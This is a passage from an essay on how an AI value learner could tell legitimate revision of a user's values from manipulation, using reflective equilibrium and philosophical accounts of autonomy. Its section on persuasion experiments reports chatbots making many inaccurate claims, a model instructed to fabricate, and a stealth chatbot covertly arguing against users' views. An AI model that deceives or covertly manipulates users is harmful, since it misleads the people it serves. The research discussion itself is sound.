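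Some philosophers would extend the definition to algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to do this, such as tracing the manipulation to a designer who didn't take enough care. That may be the right way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't help with the server fault, because there might be nobody to blame for it.

The test would also reject changes that the assistant should accept. Suppose the campaign sends Mara a fair review of all the evidence on fish and pain, to win her trust so that it can deceive her later. If she reads it carefully and moves to 7, the assistant should accept the change, even though the campaign's motives are bad.

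A value learner therefore needs a test of how the influence produced its effect on the recipient. In Mara's case, the test is whether she was moved by relevant reasons or mostly by the timing, the selection of evidence and her weakness for guilt. We can make this more precise by asking what she would have concluded if she had seen the missing evidence too, on an ordinary afternoon. This test is harder to apply than one based on intentions, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and how much weight they deserve.

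The influencer's aims are still useful as evidence. If a sender profits from Mara's 7, the assistant should suspect that it has left something out. A campaign, unlike a server fault, will also send more videos if they work. And when the assistant itself is the influencer, it has to choose its words before it knows their effect. Klenk's account is helpful there, because a designer can check whether the system selects messages only for their power to change people's minds. (Some systems have an incentive to do exactly that.)

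### Nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far chatbots move people's views and how accurate their claims are. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and then rated it again. In the treatment group, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

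The average persuasive condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbot made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

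The falsehoods may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion increased with the number of claims, but they found no evidence that inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive when the number of claims was held fixed. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

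The accounts of manipulation disagree about these conversations:

- **Bypassing reason.** This account mostly clears the chatbots, because participants read arguments and replied to them, and the chatbots that offered more information were more persuasive. The hidden-influence version mostly clears them too, since people could see that the chatbot was arguing for a position, though not which of its claims were false.
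- **Pressure.** This account also clears them, since participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee.
- **Trickery.** The verdict depends on whether anyone meant to mislead. The most effective instruction asked for high-quality facts, so if the false claims were errors, nobody tricked anyone. The model with instructions to fabricate is the clearest case of trickery. To say more, we would have to know whether a language model can itself take a claim to be false.
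- **Carelessness.** Some of the chatbots were manipulative regardless of their accuracy. In one condition, the system generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This step didn't check whether the reply revealed any reasons, so the verdict would be the same if every claim had been true.
- **Effect on the recipient.** The verdict differs from person to person. Someone who changed her mind because of an accurate and relevant fact has learned something, but someone who changed it because of an invented statistic has not. The 9.4 points combine both kinds of change in unknown proportions. Even the accurate claims may have misled people, because each chatbot argued for only one side.

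An experiment on conspiracy theories gives a better idea of what one-sided accuracy can do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a model argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. In their first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Participants thought that the model promoting the theory had better arguments and was no more biased than the model arguing against it. The assistant would therefore learn very little by asking Mara whether a source treated her fairly.

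Costello and colleagues later told the model to use only accurate arguments. Among claims promoting a theory, the share that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the theories still rose, by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of them false. The remaining false claims may explain part of this rise, and selective use of true claims probably explains part of it too.

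Secrecy is also a poor guide to how far an influence has moved someone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. This may be mainly because the hidden arguments rarely reached anyone, since 40% of the people with the stealth chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. Hidden persuasion might have more effect if it came up every evening, as Mara's videos do.

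### The same 7 with different histories

Whether someone was manipulated into a value depends on how they came to hold it, so we can't tell from Mara's 7 alone. Asking whether 7 is a reasonable answer doesn't help either, because the insincere environmentalist manipulated her voters into a view that good arguments support, and people who reason honestly sometimes end up with bad views.

How long a value lasts does not show whether it was implanted or considered. People forget good arguments, and they can go on believing a false claim for years if nobody corrects it, as a cult member might. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but nothing suggests that the part that lasted came from the accurate claims.

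In the conspiracy experiment, a correction reversed the effect within minutes. Participants in the first study who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which the model admitted the deception and rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. The correction must therefore have done more than cancel the first conversation, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the original change was manipulation. The researchers could make this correction only because they had a transcript of what the model had told each person. Mara's assistant would need a similar record of which videos she saw, how the sender chose them and what they left out. It can't recover any of that from her ratings, even if she answers 7 every night for a year.

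## Legitimate revision: changing one's values for reasons

Even if the assistant had the full record of Mara's videos, including who chose each one, what it left out and how she was feeling when she watched it, it would still have to know what to look for. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral choices shifted over time and faces the same problem. If a change is legitimate, a designer can give the later answers more weight, and if it is noise, the designer can use a method that resists noise. To choose between these, the designer has to know why the answers changed. A gradual drift, for example, might come from people working out what they think.

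### Three ways to come to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that whether a change in values is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new value is good. When someone's values change, so do the standards they would use to judge the change, so it's unclear which standards should decide whether it was an improvement. Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes procedures. For example, a voter can think a government won power fairly but has terrible policies.

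She describes three people who don't care for jazz at first and end up loving it. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system shows Finley many videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

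All three now love the same music, so the new value can't be what makes Elsa's case troubling. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Elsa may have chosen her first meeting freely, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep her from changing course. Finley's case falls between these two. Finley didn't seek out jazz, and the platform had commercial reasons to keep the videos coming and may have encouraged compulsive watching, but that is still far from drugging someone. Ammann acknowledges such gray areas and offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account.

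Mara's case resembles Finley's, though it is somewhat worse. She can close the app whenever she likes, but the campaign sends its videos when she is least likely to close it.

People can also lose the ability to correct their values when no one is manipulating them. Ammann uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which an explicit measure narrows what people notice. Students who concentrate on their grades may stop paying attention to their curiosity and then have trouble noticing what the grades leave out. If Mara's assistant offers her only meals that score well on the four things it asks about, she may never have an unusual dinner and learn from it that she cares about something else, such as cooking with her neighbors. Ammann thinks blocking legitimate changes can wrong people too.

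One objection to Ammann's criterion is that some good changes can't be reversed. If a rope bridge is safe to cross only without stopping, someone might give up the chance to turn around, and both they and a better-informed version of themselves might approve. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but points out that we don't know what the better-informed self would approve, and that there might be several such selves who disagree. She accepts that her criterion rules out some good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful, because she expects worse results without the criterion.

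Being free to stop a process at any time also seems less important than choosing it in the first place. A patient who checks into a locked clinic for a month to beat an addiction can't change course, but she chose to be locked in and knew why, whereas Elsa didn't know what kind of process she was entering.

### Choosing a change before understanding it

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know beforehand what some of the largest changes in their life will be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she is interested in experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change their core preferences. Her main example is having a first child. A woman who values quiet evenings might see parenthood as a loss beforehand and a gain afterwards, and each judgment could be correct by the standards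 she holds at the time. We can't just side with the later judgment, because Elsa is presumably glad about her change too.

According to Bykvist (2015), Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that such a choice is rational only if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be good. Wanting to make that discovery would be an odd reason to have a child.

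Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Harman suggests that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone an idea of what parenthood is like. Other people's reports might also help. If half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, an expectant mother might conclude that she has a 50% chance of feeling the same. But Moss points out that she must first rule out belonging to a group with a different rate, such as people who decline an epidural. An assistant with millions of users could collect similar reports about, for example, giving up meat. But it would have the same trouble finding the right comparison group for Mara, and everyone who reported being glad would be judging by the values they had acquired.

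Agnes Callard describes *aspiration*, in which people work toward caring about something they so far understand only in part. She rejects the picture of a single leap from old values to new ones. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, illustrates this with two students in a music class who both want a good grade. Brad doesn't mind whether he learns to appreciate music, but Jane would refuse any shortcut that didn't also help her appreciate it. She can't say exactly what she hopes to get out of the class, and she sometimes has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

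Callard says that Jane acts on a *proleptic reason*, which reflects both what appeals to her now, such as the grade, and what would move the person she is trying to become. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that this can't be an ordinary reason based on her existing values, because learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has. Parenthood can work like this too. Thomason's review, *Aspiration*, describes prospective parents who imagine having children and spend time with other people's. Their decision to go ahead is one step in a longer process.

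Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain how someone comes to value something new. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and clearing his head, so he kept running until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and they changed as running became easier and he noticed more in it.

A value learner doesn't need to settle that dispute. On either view, Jane's change of values is rational. An assistant that watched only how she listens would misread the change, because it would see that she needs chocolate to finish a symphony and infer that she dislikes music. Her refusal to take shortcuts is better evidence of what she is trying to value.

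Aspiration explains how someone can rationally set out to change their values. But we can't use it to decide which changes to trust, since someone could have an inkling that a cult's way of life is valuable and work just as hard to adopt its values. It also doesn't cover people like Finley, who weren't trying to change.

### Learning where a value came from

The philosopher John Christman proposed a criterion for autonomy based on a value's history. As quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020), it says that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when attending to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing inhibit her reflection, and that it be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

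This works well for Finley, who doesn't need to have had any inkling about jazz beforehand. We can show Finley how the recommender system chose the videos and ask whether that is a problem. The assistant could show Mara how the campaign chose hers. If she says that knowing this would have made her stop watching, her 7 fails the test.

But people can object to how they acquired a value and still have good reason to keep it. A pianist may love playing but hate how her teacher drilled her. Mara might be furious about the targeting and still think the videos taught her something true about fish. Her reaction could also depend on whether she saw the campaign's records right after a distressing video or a month later.

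*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) examines a later version of Christman's account, which requires "non-alienation". This means that the person would not feel alienated from the value itself if she reflected on its history under a variety of conditions. The requirement helps with the pianist, who does not feel alienated from her playing, and with the timing of Mara's reflection.

It helps less with Elsa, who might look back on the drugs with gratitude. Christman can reply that the cult has damaged her ability to reflect, but then we have to decide how sound reflection must be to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the general difficulty that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. If we ask her to judge those judgments, the same doubt arises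 again. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* concludes that no procedure of rational reflection can confer autonomy, because undemanding procedures face clear counterexamples and demanding ones exclude people who seem perfectly autonomous.

### Repairing an error

Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, suggests judging a change of view by the step from the old view to the new one. Sometimes we can tell that the step is an improvement without first establishing that the new view is correct, because the step removes a contradiction, clears up a confusion or takes account of something relevant that the person had ignored.

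In his simplest example, someone walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. The person rubs his eyes, looks carefully and sees that it really is there. He trusts the second look more than the first because he knows that looking carefully reduces error, even though "there is an elephant" is a far less likely conclusion than "there might be an elephant".

Taylor thinks moral change can work the same way. Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant toward his younger siblings and feels resentful all the time. He has been assuming, without quite realizing it, that the eldest child is owed more. He would never have agreed to that as a principle. Once he recognizes the assumption, he gives it up and thinks his earlier behavior was wrong.

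Mara's change fits this pattern if she said 4 because she assumed that fish feel nothing. Her new answer takes account of evidence of pain that she had left out. It doesn't follow that 7 is the right number. Taylor says that such arguments are only comparative, so the new view is better than the old one but might be replaced by a third. That suits a value learner, which has to decide whether to update but doesn't need to find Mara's final values.

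*Full-Stack Alignment* similarly counts one value as an improvement on another if it addresses an error or omission in the other. It adds that a person can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values by finding a more comprehensive one. For example, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

The paper also describes Moral Graph Elicitation, a way of asking people about such improvements. A language model interviews participants about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is encouraging for a method that has to work among people who disagree, but participants in a fair process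 could still mistake a popular change for a wise one.

A related weakness of Taylor's criterion is that people can believe they have corrected an error when they haven't. Elsa might say that she used to be too confused to hear what jazz had to offer. Pete's parents told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and he came to describe himself the same way. In Taylor's story, that description is accurate. But a family could also persuade a boy with a real grievance to describe himself that way, and he might feel the same relief. To tell the two boys apart, we would have to know whether each boy's grievance was justified.

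### What would undo the change?

A *dependence test* is another way to check whether a reason produced a change. If someone made the change for that reason, it should lapse when she learns that the reason is false. Taylor comes close to this test when he says that Pete's old belief "couldn't survive his recognizing its real nature".

Let $V_0$ be Mara's rating before the change, $V_1$ her rating after it, and $V_{-R}$ the rating she would give if she learned that reason $R$ was false and nothing else changed. The share of the change that depends on $R$ is

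$$\frac{V_1 - V_{-R}}{V_1 - V_0}$$

Suppose she went from 4 to 7 and would drop to 5 if the evidence of pain in fish turned out to be wrong. Then two of the three points she moved depend on that evidence. The third comes from something else, which could be another reason or the guilt that the videos stirred up.

This can separate people whose answers are equally steady. If a cult member keeps her 7 after learning that the founder faked all the evidence for it, she has some other reason for it, or none. A member who would reconsider her 7 is still open to correction.

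The assistant shouldn't lie to Mara to find out which kind of 7 she has. It can ask what she would say if the evidence turned out to be wrong, but people may predict their own reactions badly. Real corrections are hard to interpret too. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, the correction more than reversed the original change, so the formula would give a meaningless share above 1.

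A share of zero doesn't prove that the change was unreasonable, either. Mara might have two reasons, each enough on its own to move her from 4 to 7. If she lost either one she would stay at 7, so each gets a share of zero, although she would go back to 4 if she lost both. The assistant therefore has to test reasons together as well as one at a time.

A value can also persist after the reasons for adopting it are gone. If Katsafanas learned that running does nothing to clear the head, he would presumably go on running, because he now loves it for its own sake. Jane's love of music could likewise outlast every reason she had for taking the class. Callard's aspirants are trying to acquire values that no longer depend on their original reasons, so under the dependence test, their success would count against them.

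Passing the test doesn't make a change acceptable either. If the campaign invents a study and Mara would go back to 4 on learning that it was fake, her 7 depends entirely on the study. She has responded sensibly to what she believes, but once the assistant knows the study is fake, it should tell her and shouldn't act on the 7.

### Upbringing and poor options

Children don't choose their upbringing and mostly can't leave it. Mara's grandmother taught her that cooking trout for the family is important when Mara was far too young to question it. If legitimate values must come from a process that the person directed, hardly anyone's earliest values are legitimate. Ammann names parenting and education as cases to test her account on, but she hasn't worked out how it applies to them. She could ask whether the child grew up able to revise what they had learned, which would favor Mara's grandmother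 over a parent who punished every question.

Christman's criterion gives a sensible answer for Mara, who thinks back to her grandmother's kitchen and sees nothing to resist. But someone with a much harsher upbringing might see nothing to resist either, because that upbringing also shaped how she judges it. Taylor's criterion doesn't apply to a first value, since there is no earlier one to repair. The dependence test can at least separate the values Mara learned that rest on refutable claims from those that don't. If her grandmother told her that fish feel nothing, any value that rests on this should lapse when Mara finds out otherwise, but her attachment to the family meal doesn't rest on such a claim.

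*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people have adjusted to the options available to them. The political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses the more serious case of people who unconsciously adapt to oppression. For example, a woman who grew up where girls weren't allowed to go to school might sincerely say that she doesn't want an education.

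If someone comes to want only what she can have, and she didn't direct this change, it fails Ammann's criterion, even if nobody set out to alter what she wants. It would pass if she had deliberately learned to be content with what she can have.

Christman's criterion might accept the woman's preference, since she may not object to its history. He could reject it if her circumstances had prevented her from reflecting at all, but he says in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) that it is unclear whether typical victims of oppression are in that position. Other philosophers also require *substantive independence*, which means that people must be free of certain outside constraints when they form their preferences. This would exclude her preference, but it could also exclude that of a nun who thought carefully before taking a vow of obedience. The concept of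 autonomy would then no longer be neutral between different ways of life.

The dependence test gives a strange result when a preference adapts to what is available. Suppose Mara stopped wanting fish when the only fishmonger in town closed, and wants it again as soon as another opens. Her preference has changed with the facts, just as it would if she had changed it for a reason. We can object that being unable to buy fish is no reason to like it less, and Taylor could say that the fox has made an error about the grapes. But both replies depend on already knowing what counts as a reason for wanting something.

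### Grief and illness

Nobody chooses to lose a husband or become terminally ill, and people can't stop the changes that follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience cites the philosopher Chung, who wrote about his own approaching death and how it separated him from people who weren't dying. Truly accepting that one is dying changes one's priorities in ways that are hard to explain to others.

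Ammann's criterion seems too strict here. If a dying woman stops caring about her career and wants to spend her time with her sister, it would be cruel for an assistant to keep booking meetings because she hadn't directed the change in her values. She can still reflect on her new priorities, and perhaps that is enough self-determination. Christman's criterion fits, because she may wish she had never become ill without wishing she had responded to the illness differently. Taylor's also fits, because she may have noticed something she used to ignore, such as how little time anyone has.

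But illness can also distort people's values. A severely depressed man may stop caring about his friends and believe that he is finally seeing them clearly. If depression has changed how he reflects, he won't object to how his values changed, and he will say that he corrected an error. An assistant that dropped his friends from its plans would make his illness worse.

Now suppose the woman's diagnosis was a mistake and she is healthy. Under a simple dependence test, her new priorities should lapse. Some of them should, like her decision to spend all her savings this year. But if the scare made her realize she had been neglecting her sister, she still has good reason to keep seeing her, because the neglect was real. The diagnosis was her reason for spending the savings, but it only prompted her to notice the neglect. The assistant needs to know this difference to apply the test, and the woman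 may not be sure of it herself.

### A sound argument from a bad source

Suppose again that the campaign sends Mara a fair review of the evidence only to win her trust. Her move to 7 easily meets most of the criteria, because she could have stopped reading, has corrected an omission, and would go back to 4 if the evidence were discredited.

Christman's criterion is less predictable. When Mara learns why the campaign sent the review, she may feel used and wish she had never opened it. She might then reject the review's good argument because of who sent it. The later version of the criterion may avoid this, since she can resent the campaign without feeling alienated from her concern for fish.

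The criteria do worse when the campaign sends only the six findings that support its case and leaves out the four that don't. Each of the six is true and relevant, so Mara has repaired six omissions. Her 7 depends on them in the right way, and none will turn out to be false. To catch the problem, the assistant would have to ask about the four missing findings, not just what would happen if her reasons were false.

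### Which reasons count

All of these criteria depend on an independent judgment about reasons. For Taylor's, we need one to identify an error or a relevant omission. To apply the dependence test, we have to decide what counts as a reason, as the example of the closed fishmonger shows. Christman's criterion requires a standard for when reflection is working properly.

Ammann's criterion looks more promising because whether someone can stop or turn back seems to be a plain fact about her situation, but good arguments can also change people in ways they can't reverse. Once Mara has understood the evidence that fish feel pain, she can't simply decide to believe that they don't. If we say that the evidence leaves her free but a cult's drugs would not, we are relying on the difference between a good reason and a mere cause.

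*Full-Stack Alignment* finds the same problem in economists' attempts to correct for the effects of bias and missing information on people's preferences. Someone has to say what counts as full information and which conditions make a choice unreliable, and the preferences themselves don't determine either.

A designer could ignore reasons and just limit how much the assistant changes people. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline policy. The designer would cap both the total difference over time and how quickly it grows. This would limit the damage an assistant could do by mistake. But a cap treats a sound argument and a manipulative one alike, and somebody still has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

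Applying these criteria is often easier than deciding what Mara should value. People who disagree about how much fish matter can still agree that evidence of pain is relevant, that her being lonely on a particular evening is not, and that she should see all ten findings. The cases of the closed fishmonger and the woman who says she never wanted to go to school are harder. An assistant can offer that woman a course and see whether she becomes interested, but if she turns it down, the assistant will have to decide how much weight to give her answer.

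## Reflective equilibrium as a standard of stability

Every test of legitimate revision requires someone to decide which reasons count. Reflective equilibrium makes that decision by how well a view fits the rest of what the person believes. Under this standard, Mara should doubt her 7 if it conflicts with nearly everything else she thinks about food and animals, and keep it if it fits better than her old 4 did.

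### The method in four steps

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic idea in 1955, when he asked what justifies the rules of logic. His answer was that we adjust the rules and the inferences we accept to each other until they agree. John Rawls applied this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed the more demanding version that most philosophers now have in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a process that goes roughly like this:

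1. Keep only *considered judgments*, which a person makes under conditions that favor getting them right. For Rawls, she must be able to judge well (she knows the relevant facts), be in a position to do so (she isn't scared or upset), and want to get it right (she doesn't stand to gain or lose by the answer).
2. Look for principles that fit these judgments and extend them to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, change one of them. Neither automatically wins.
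4. Test both against background theories, such as findings from biology or psychology, and against rival principles and the arguments for them.

Someone who only finds principles that match her initial judgments, with minor adjustments, reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. A *wide* one requires the fourth step, which taken literally means considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

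Background theories are useful only if they have some support of their own. Suppose Mara's only reason for believing that fish suffer is that she already feels that eating them is wrong. Her belief then gives her no additional reason not to eat them. Daniels's *independence constraint* rules out this circularity by requiring background theories to rest on different judgments from the ones behind the principles they support.

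### One round with Mara

One Sunday, Mara goes through everything she has told the assistant about animals. She throws out the 7 from the bus and a 9 that she gave at midnight after a video had made her cry. That leaves four judgments:

- It's wrong to buy eggs from caged hens just because they are cheaper.
- It's fine to eat fish, however they died.
- Her grandmother's trout is worth cooking for the family.
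- Animal suffering should get a weight of 4 in her meal plans.

She tries out the principle that it's wrong to make an animal suffer badly for a slightly cheaper or tastier meal. This explains her view about the eggs, and it doesn't conflict with her view about the fish as long as she assumes that fish feel nothing. She could stop here, in a narrow equilibrium, and keep her 4.

Then she reads the evidence that fish feel pain, and the principle now rules out most of the fish she buys. She could restrict it to mammals and birds, but her best reason is that fish don't scream, and she doesn't believe that quiet animals suffer less. So she gives up her second judgment. She keeps her judgment about the family trout, because it matters to her as more than a slightly tastier meal, but she decides to buy it from a farm that stuns its fish before slaughter.

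She also considers two rival views, a friend's that no meal can justify killing an animal and her brother's that animals don't matter at all. She would have to give up the trout to agree with her friend, and her objection to caged hens to agree with her brother. She is surer of both judgments than of either argument. She raises the weight to 6 and tells the assistant.

### Steady, but open to revision

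A running average gives every new answer the same weight, whereas in reflective equilibrium an answer's weight depends on how it connects with everything else. The slip on the bus has no support, so it drops out. The evidence about fish directly changes only one belief, but a judgment and a number change as a result. This is close to what the invariance and responsiveness conditions require, and Mara's own principles help determine which differences are relevant.

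The result is stable only for now. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". If the research on fish pain turned out to be wrong, Mara would have a reason to move back toward 4. A dogmatist who refuses to consider such evidence may be in narrow equilibrium but can't be in a wide one. The method can also reveal problems that the reflection test misses, because a consistent set of answers can still conflict with a principle or a fact.

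However, the filter in the first step is less useful than one might hope. Rawls excluded people who stand to gain or lose by the answer, which makes sense for a judge or a legislator. But Mara eats the meals, so applying his rule strictly would exclude nearly everything she says about them. The assistant needs to know how much she enjoys trout, and that enjoyment distorts her judgment only when it leads her to believe that trout feel nothing.

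Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment before reflection has started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels a weak, unclear attraction to equality. Discarding such hesitant judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve the person's views. Mara, similarly, may have felt slightly uneasy about fish for years before she read anything about them. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* goes further and argues that the method works better without Rawls's preselection. As a middle course, a value learner could keep the doubtful answers, note what is wrong with each, and give them less weight.

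The filter also doesn't remove framing effects, since a calm and well-informed person can still answer differently when the wording changes. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers were susceptible to framing and to the order of the cases they judged, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced this. Defenders of the method reply that psychology is one of the background theories, so people can learn about these effects and compensate. That's fair, but it's hard to compensate correctly, because Mara can know that the wording changed her answer without knowing which of the two answers to keep.

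### Scoring a position

"Mutual adjustment" is vague, and for decades critics and defenders argued about a method that nobody had specified precisely. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic and the logical links between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and her *theory* is a set of principles from the same list. Three scores measure how good her position is:

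- *Account* measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* is lower when she has dropped or reversed commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

With commitments *C*, theory *T* and initial commitments *C*₀, the overall score is a weighted sum:

$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C,C_0), \qquad \alpha_A+\alpha_S+\alpha_F = 1$$

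The computer picks the theory that scores best given the current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the score never falls and there are finitely many positions.

*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates the model with a person who starts with three commitments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may turn a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone explains the first and third commitments but contradicts the second. With Freivogel's weights, the person adopts the principle and concludes that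 the bystander must not turn the trolley after all.

Other weights could have saved the original verdict. To see how, suppose that Mara can either keep her exemption for fish, which requires a patchwork of rules, or give it up and rely on one principle. Both positions score 1 on account. Keeping the exemption scores 0.4 on systematicity and 1 on faithfulness, and giving it up scores 0.9 and 0.6. (These scores are invented.) With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, which Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples,

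$$Z_{\text{keep}} = 0.35 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.67, \qquad Z_{\text{revise}} \approx 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.91$$

If we swap the weights on systematicity and faithfulness, keeping the exemption wins 0.94 to 0.77. Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, but they don't say what the weights should be. A designer who sets them for Mara is deciding how strongly her past views should bind her, which is much like choosing a learning rate.

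The step-by-step search usually finds the best available position. In 500 runs with random starting commitments, 95% ended at a position with the highest possible score. Three-quarters of these were also *full* equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. In runs that varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) then tested four versions of the model over a much broader range of settings. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that the paper drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform.

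### Different starting points and different routes

Rawls raised, but did not answer, the question of whether someone like Mara would reach the same views if she had started with different ones or met the arguments in another order.

Freivogel looked for an answer by running the model on 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium. Of these 13,621, 77% could each lead to only one equilibrium, and the rest could lead to several because the computer broke ties at random. Two people, each with their own starting point, are less likely to agree. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point could lead to only one end point, and both starting points led to the same one in 648 of those pairs (27%).

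People who reach different end points may still have moved closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise occurred because many of the random starting points contradicted themselves and so couldn't be compatible with anything.

Critics have also worried that the method could justify any view. Freivogel checked this by running the model from all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of links. For a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they ended in only about 22 different ones. But for every sentence, some equilibrium accepted it and another rejected it. From a single starting point, the range of outcomes was almost never that wide (8 cases out of 30,879). This is moderately reassuring for an assistant with one user, who has only one starting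 point, but less so for a system that has to serve people with very different starting points.

These simulations can't show whether the order of arguments matters, because the simulated person sees every sentence at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes a model in which cases arrive one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central example and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the simulated person can ignore the intuition, come back to the case later, change the central example, or change the limit.

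In communities of ten such people, those who started with different principles reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even people with the same principle and the same intuitions often reached different equilibria, because they resolved some conflicts differently and each choice affected the later ones. They diverged more when they saw the cases in different orders and when they had more intuitions, since each intuition is another chance for a conflict.

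The model probably exaggerates the effect of order, because a person in the model can never reconsider a case she has accepted or rejected, so early cases restrict everything that follows. Mara can reconsider, as she did about fish. But if she had spent a year building her views around a principle that exempts fish, she would have had more to undo, and might have explained the evidence away.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a sensible reply to the problem of multiple equilibria. Two people who disagree can go back over the steps where they diverged and ask who chose better at each one. If neither made a worse choice, perhaps both views are justified. An assistant still has to order dinner even if both are. If Mara's judgments support two equilibria, one at 5 and one at 7, it can choose meals that are acceptable in both, as it would when her preferences are incomplete. It can do something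 similar for a family whose members all reject caged eggs for different reasons. In his later work, Rawls hoped that people with different moral outlooks could agree on political principles in this way.

The assistant can also raise Mara's early judgments again after she has heard the later arguments. This matters because somebody usually controls the order in which she encounters evidence and arguments. The campaign does this by sending the footage first and never sending the counterevidence. The assistant also does it when it decides what to raise tonight and what to leave for next month.

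### When the starting judgments are unreliable

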